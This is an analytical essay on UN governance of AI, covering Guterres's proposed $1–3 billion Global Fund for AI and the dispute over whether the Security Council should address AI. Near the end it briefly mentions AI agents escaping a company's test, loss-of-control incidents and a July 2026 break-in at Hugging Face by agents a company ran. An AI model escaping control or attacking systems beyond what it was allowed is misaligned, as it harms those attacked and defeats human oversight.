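Guyana and Sierra Leone had wanted funding. When states adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, they asked Guterres for "innovative voluntary financing options" instead of creating a fund. He published these options in July 2025 as report A/79/966. *Objective 5.9*, a United Nations web page that tracks this commitment, marks it as completed because he submitted the report.

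Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI, starting with $1 billion to $3 billion. It would mainly help countries he called "AI nascent", which have unreliable internet and electricity, few experts and little usable data. Over two to four years, grants would help a first group of these countries acquire basic computing power, train people and try out AI in fields such as health and farming. Divided equally among the 44 countries then on the UN's list of least developed countries, $3 billion would come to about $68 million each. That could pay for a useful start, but not for building models that compete with the best.

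Governments and charities would provide most of the money. Guterres also suggested less usual sources:

- Large technology companies could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. They would need $2 trillion to $10 trillion of transactions to raise $1 billion.
- Donor governments could promise payments over many years, and the fund could borrow against those promises by selling bonds. This would let it spend the money early.
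- Creditors could cancel part of a poor country's debt if it spent an equivalent amount on AI.

All three have weaknesses. Guterres compared the company donations to a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But France, the largest contributor, collects that charge as a tax, whereas a technology company could stop donating at any time. The bonds follow a successful model for vaccines, which can protect a child for life, but AI chips become outdated within a few years, so donors might still be paying for them long after countries had replaced them. Cancelling debt frees money only if the country would otherwise have repaid it. A government that had already stopped paying would be committing to new spending it might be unable to afford.

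Guterres also wanted a platform where donors could coordinate, because many were announcing programmes separately and some had not said where the money would come from. An African summit in 2025, for example, had announced a $60 billion AI fund. That fund would not help countries outside Africa, such as Guyana. He calculated that even if it covered all 54 African countries, recent international announcements might still miss 48 vulnerable states elsewhere.

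The appeal continued at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first summit in its series to take place in the Global South, according to *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a paper from the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits* (2026) quotes Guterres as saying that the future of AI could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires". In the United Nations text of his speech, he said the $3 billion for the fund was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true only of companies that take in more than $300 billion a year. No company or government has to contribute to the fund.

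He did report some progress, saying that states had formed a network to exchange knowledge and cooperate on AI training, as his advisory body had recommended and Guyana had requested. A network can share courses and experts cheaply, but its members still need money for computers and electricity.

Participants in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance discussed the same shortages in July 2026. The programme included a session on access to AI, skills in high-performance computing and open-source models. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, an article from a civil-society project, reports that participants called for more investment in computing power, data and skills. They also wanted developing countries to be able to build and govern AI as well as use it, which is close to what Algeria had asked for in 2024. It is unclear whether anyone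 has paid into the global fund since Guterres's appeal in New Delhi.

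## Does AI belong in the Security Council?

Guyana, Sierra Leone and Mozambique asked for money and training, none of which required a decision by the Security Council. Russia has argued since 2023 that AI in general does not require one either, because other bodies can deal with it. The Council has legal authority to respond when someone's use of AI threatens the peace. It is much more doubtful that the Council should write rules for the technology, and most of the proposals members made did not call for that.

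### Russia's case

In July 2023 Dmitry Polyanskiy told the UN Security Council that it was not an obvious place to discuss AI. He said the British concept note listed "a disparate set of technological trends" without showing a real connection between AI and international peace. He argued that states first had to establish what the threats were and how serious, which was a job for experts and would probably take years. He said experts had already begun this work in the Geneva group on autonomous weapons and the General Assembly's working group on the security of digital technology, and that duplicating it would be counterproductive.

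According to the UN Security Council record, Vassily Nebenzia said in December 2024 that AI was a global issue and that it would be wrong to limit the discussion to the Council. The Summit of the Future had outlined which parts of the UN would deal with AI, and the Council was not among them. He also accused the United States of wanting rules that would exempt some countries and industries. He cited the World Trade Organization as a precedent, saying Washington had helped to create it and was now blocking it.

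Polyanskiy spoke for Russia again in September 2025 and added that the Council's fifteen members, many of them Western, should not set rules on AI for everyone else.

Russia had this preference for other forums before AI came up. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) traces the General Assembly's work on digital security to a Russian resolution of 1998. In 2018 another Russian resolution created a working group on the subject, open to every UN member.

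Some countries that were not at odds with the West partly agreed. In 2023 Brazil's ambassador called the General Assembly the best forum for a long-term discussion of AI, because all states belong to it. He warned the Council not to "overly securitize" a mostly civilian technology, since governments might then treat ordinary uses of AI as security problems. But he wanted the Council to be ready to respond to incidents. Ghana also thought all UN members should take part in developing the principles for AI.

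The complaint about membership has some basis. In September 2025, six of the Council's fifteen members belonged to NATO, compared with 32 of the 193 UN member states. However, Russia needs less protection from that imbalance than almost any other country because it can veto any rule the Council might adopt. The complaint would be stronger coming from a country without a veto, such as Algeria or Brazil.

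Russia's list of alternatives is also incomplete. The UN's new scientific panel and global dialogue cover only non-military AI, and the Geneva group covers only autonomous weapons. The Assembly's work on digital security covers how states behave in cyberspace. These bodies can develop rules and share evidence, but none can impose sanctions or send peacekeepers when someone uses AI in a particular war.

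### Can the Council deal with AI's effects without regulating it?

Slovenia and Switzerland offered the best reply to Russia. In 2024 Slovenia's Ondina Blokar Drobič wanted the Council to respond to the risks of AI within its existing mandates and its work on particular countries, and called the Council's role "complementary" to the General Assembly's. Switzerland had said in 2023 that the Council should follow the Assembly's lead on the law. On this view, the Assembly would decide how states should use AI in general, while the Council would examine the effects of AI in particular places, such as Sudan.

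The UN Charter supports this division of labour. Security Council Report points out that the Charter's rules on force are about effects and do not single out particular weapons. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that these rules apply "regardless of the weapons employed". The Council may investigate any situation that could lead to a dispute between countries. It can impose sanctions, including on communications, if it finds a threat to the peace.

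The Council has also interpreted "threat to the peace" broadly. In 2014 it applied the phrase to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa but did not try to regulate medicine. It could respond to an AI-assisted attack on a country's power grid in the same way, without deciding how companies should train their models.

Russia itself has used the Council to discuss a new technology. In 2014 it organised an open debate on trends in peacekeeping that covered unarmed drones, which UN missions were using in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Mali. The Council didn't need a worldwide treaty on drones to discuss whether they helped peacekeepers.

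The line between effects and rules is not always clear, though. Suppose the Council imposed sanctions on a company for selling targeting software to a militia. The decision would concern one war, but other companies would study it to learn what they could safely sell. A series of such decisions could become a set of rules.

The Council's experience with climate change suggests that Russia might reject even the narrower approach. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution that would have made climate risks a regular part of the Council's work on conflicts, without regulating emissions. Twelve members voted for it. Russia vetoed it, India also voted against it, and China abstained. Russia argued that the subject belonged in other forums, much as it later did about AI.

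### Where the other permanent members stand

In 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said the Council could study in depth how AI was affecting conflicts and add to the UN's tools for peace. He also claimed that China had been the first to bring AI to the Council's attention, at an informal meeting it hosted in 2021. He supported a "central coordinating role" for the United Nations as a whole in the general governance of AI.

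In December 2024 his successor, Fu Cong, called on the UN to become the "main channel" for governing AI and gave the Council no task of its own. In September 2025 China called the Council's role "indispensable". These statements are compatible because the Council is part of the UN, and Fu was arguing against rules made by small groups of rich countries, not against the Council. The 2025 statement is closer than the 2024 one to what China said in 2023, but stronger. It also set China apart from Russia, which often votes with China.

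China has good reasons to like both the Council and the General Assembly. It has a veto in the Council and many supporters among developing countries in the Assembly, whereas it does not belong to the Group of Seven. Calling the Council indispensable also committed China to very little, since the word leaves open what the Council should do.

In 2023 France called the UN an "irreplaceable framework" without giving the Council a separate role. It was more specific in 2024, when it wanted the Council to consider AI in its peacekeeping operations and explore using AI to monitor sanctions. In September 2025 it limited the Council's role to matters within its mandate.

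That limit excludes copyright, jobs and most commercial uses of AI. It excludes much less on security, because the Council largely decides for itself what threatens the peace. France's own meeting on loss of control in September 2026 shows how broadly it reads the mandate. The incidents behind that meeting involved companies' computers, and the parties were not at war.

Britain has been fairly consistent. James Cleverly justified the first meeting by saying that AI would affect the Council's work, and in 2024 Britain focused on practical uses in peacekeeping. The United States changed its position most. In 2023 it said the Council already had experience with "dual-use" (civilian and military) technologies, and in 2024 Blinken wanted members to help enforce norms. By 2025 the United States, like Russia, opposed a role for the Council.

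Shortly before the Korean debate, Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) described members as increasingly aware of AI's importance for security but divided over what the Council should do about it. Two permanent members were opposed, and either could veto any proposal that needed a resolution.

### What did countries want the Council to do?

The table lists the main proposals, starting with those that would require the least. France made its suggestion in December 2024, and the others date from September 2025.

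| Proposal | Supporters | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Regular briefings by the Secretary-General | Slovenia | Agreement on a schedule |
| AI in peacekeeping and sanctions monitoring | France, Guyana, Denmark | Money, trained staff and, for peacekeeping, the host country's cooperation |
| A survey of military uses of AI | Sierra Leone | Governments willing to disclose what their armed forces do |
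| Audit standards | Panama | Technical experts and agreement on what auditors should check |
| Duties to keep AI from non-state groups | Morocco | A binding resolution and new laws in many countries |

Slovenia's proposal addresses a real weakness. AI has no agenda item of its own and no regular reporting cycle. Security Council Report counted 23 meetings on technology between 2016 and 2025, nearly two thirds of them informal. Regular briefings would make discussion of AI depend less on which country holds the presidency, but they would not oblige members to act.

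The proposals on peacekeeping and sanctions fit the Council's existing work best. Japan suggested in 2023 that AI could help monitor sanctions, warn of conflicts and counter disinformation about peacekeepers. To help monitor sanctions, software could compare ships' reported positions with satellite images and flag vessels that had switched off their trackers. Outside the Council, a Swiss university was already developing a prototype analysis tool for the UN's crisis centre, and Britain was writing a paper on AI in peacekeeping at the request of the UN department that runs the missions.

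Better tools do not solve political problems, however. The experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea lost their mandate because Russia vetoed its extension in March 2024, and no software could have restored it. Peacekeepers' use of AI could also alarm the countries that host them. During earlier discussions of UN drones, governments raised concerns about sovereignty and who could see the data. A system that analyses residents' phone calls or social media posts would raise the same concerns more sharply.

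The Secretary-General's 2025 report on military AI collected governments' opinions. Sierra Leone's survey would fill a gap by covering what their armed forces do. The most advanced armies would have the most to disclose and would probably be the least willing to disclose it. But a security body can commission research without making rules. Sierra Leone's Michael Imran Kanu told the UN Security Council in 2024 that the African Union's Peace and Security Council had asked that June for a study of AI's effects on peace, democracy and development in Africa.

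Panama's audit standards would be harder. An auditor needs to know what to test for, and Jack Clark told the Council in 2023 that there were no agreed standards for testing the most advanced systems. Research institutes have since worked on such tests, but the Council has no technical staff to do this work. Its members could start smaller, with standards for the AI that UN missions buy and use, because the UN can set conditions for its own suppliers without regulating anyone else's.

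### Could resolution 1540 serve as a model?

Morocco's proposal was the most ambitious because it would create duties for every country. Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in April 2004, requires all states to refuse help to non-state groups seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to enforce laws and controls that keep such weapons and related materials from these groups. A committee of Council members reviews what states have done, but the resolution sets no automatic penalty for states that don't comply.

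Resolution 1540 appeals to the permanent members as a model for a resolution on AI because it restricts terrorists and smugglers but does not require any country to give up its own weapons. A similar resolution on AI could leave every army's programmes untouched. It would also bind countries that had never negotiated or signed a treaty on the subject. Russia says the Council's fifteen members should not do this with AI, although it voted for resolution 1540.

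The main difficulty, which inspectors also face, is that a finished model is far easier to copy than nuclear material. A state could still control new releases or large purchases of chips, but it could not recover models that people already have.

The term "non-state groups" is also too broad, because it includes the companies, universities and independent programmers that build most of the world's AI. Governments clearly do not want to keep AI from all of them. A workable resolution would therefore have to name either specific groups, as sanctions lists do, or the dangerous abilities to be controlled. To choose those abilities, the Council would have to return to the technical questions that Russia wants it to leave to others.

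A narrower rule would be easier to write but might add little. Resolution 1540 already bars states from helping a terrorist group develop a biological weapon, whether or not the group uses AI. New duties would matter more for harms the resolution doesn't cover, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals or power stations.

### What has the Council taken up?

The Council has adopted much less than these countries asked for. The Geneva Graduate Institute noted in 2025 that the Council's debates in 2023 and 2024 had produced no resolution on the use of AI as a weapon, and that most members thought rules were urgent but disagreed about the conditions.

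The Council has come closest to an agreed position in presidential statement S/PRST/2024/6 of 21 October 2024, issued the same day as a briefing on science and security organised by Switzerland. In the statement, the Council expressed its determination to consider more systematically the scientific advances that could affect peace and security. Russia and the United States both accepted the statement.

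Two months later Nebenzia told the Council that it was not the right place to address AI as a subject. This did not necessarily contradict the statement, which covers science only where it affects peace. But other members can now reply that Russia has already accepted the principle and that they disagree only about which effects of AI qualify.

The statement has had little practical effect. According to Security Council Report, efforts to follow it up with analytical reports from the Secretary-General failed. Without such reports, each government relies on its own experts, and those with few experts rely on what other governments and companies tell them.

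On 31 December 2025, the last day of its term, Slovenia tried again with a smaller group. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a joint statement in which Slovenia, Denmark, France and Greece promised to "remain seized" of (continue to deal with) what AI means for the Council's mandate. They took no position on how states should govern AI. The Stimson Center saw the statement as a way to keep working on the subject without a dispute over jurisdiction. It was also a sign of how few members were ready to sign even a cautious text, since only four did, all of them European.

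The Council has found it easier to take up new technology as a counter-terrorism issue. It has had a counter-terrorism committee, on which all fifteen members sit, since resolution 1373 of 2001, and no member defends terrorists' use of new technology. In 2022 the committee adopted a declaration in Delhi on terrorists' use of the Internet, new payment methods and drones.

On 11 September 2026 the Council marked 25 years since the attacks on the United States. Global Issues reported that the briefers would focus on militants' growing use of AI, drones and encrypted messaging to recruit people and plan attacks. Members were set to adopt a presidential statement, their first on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks about new wording on technology and about which groups to name. So technology can be contentious even when the subject is terrorism. Wording about militants' AI would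 also not apply to targeting software in a national army or to an AI agent that escapes from a company's test.

### Aware but unwired

Two days before that meeting, the NYU Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University, published *Aware but Unwired*, its study of the Council and AI. The study is an analysis of institutions. It considers AI in military operations, in cyberattacks and manipulation outside open warfare, and in peacemaking and peacekeeping, and compares what each demands with what the Council is set up to do. It finds that members know about the risks and benefits but have not organised themselves to deal with either, and identifies five gaps:

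1. The Council has no regular access to technical experts on AI.
2. Its work on particular countries does not consistently cover AI.
3. Existing procedures struggle to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI.
4. Members have not worked out when AI creates a "threat to the peace" under Article 39 of the Charter, the finding that opens the way to sanctions or force.
5. The Council has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work.

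The center recommends adapting what the Council already has, because the permanent members would not agree on a new body or agenda item. It suggests, for example, holding recurring briefings and asking the experts who monitor sanctions to look for violations that involve AI. Much of this resembles what Slovenia and France had already requested.

Security Council Report reached a similar conclusion in March 2026 and proposed an informal expert group on technology, peace and security. Yi Zeng had earlier suggested a Council working group on AI, at the first meeting, arguing that experts would agree more easily than diplomats. Interested members can form an informal group without everyone's consent, as some did on climate and security in 2020. But such a group could not adopt decisions for the Council, and the members that most need persuading could stay away.

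Security Council Report also argued that the question is now how the Council should address these technologies, not whether they belong on its agenda. AI's use in war makes that view reasonable, but it is politically premature because the United States and Russia still dispute the Council's role.

The first two gaps and the last are mostly matters of working practice. A president can invite an engineer, and a mission can report on the AI it encounters. The other two are harder because the Council was designed to deal with identifiable governments and armed groups. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, investigators knew which company had run the agents, but the attack was not the work of a government or an armed group. The Council can discuss such a case if nine members agree, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. Declaring it a threat to the peace would also require the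 consent of the United States, where OpenAI is based.
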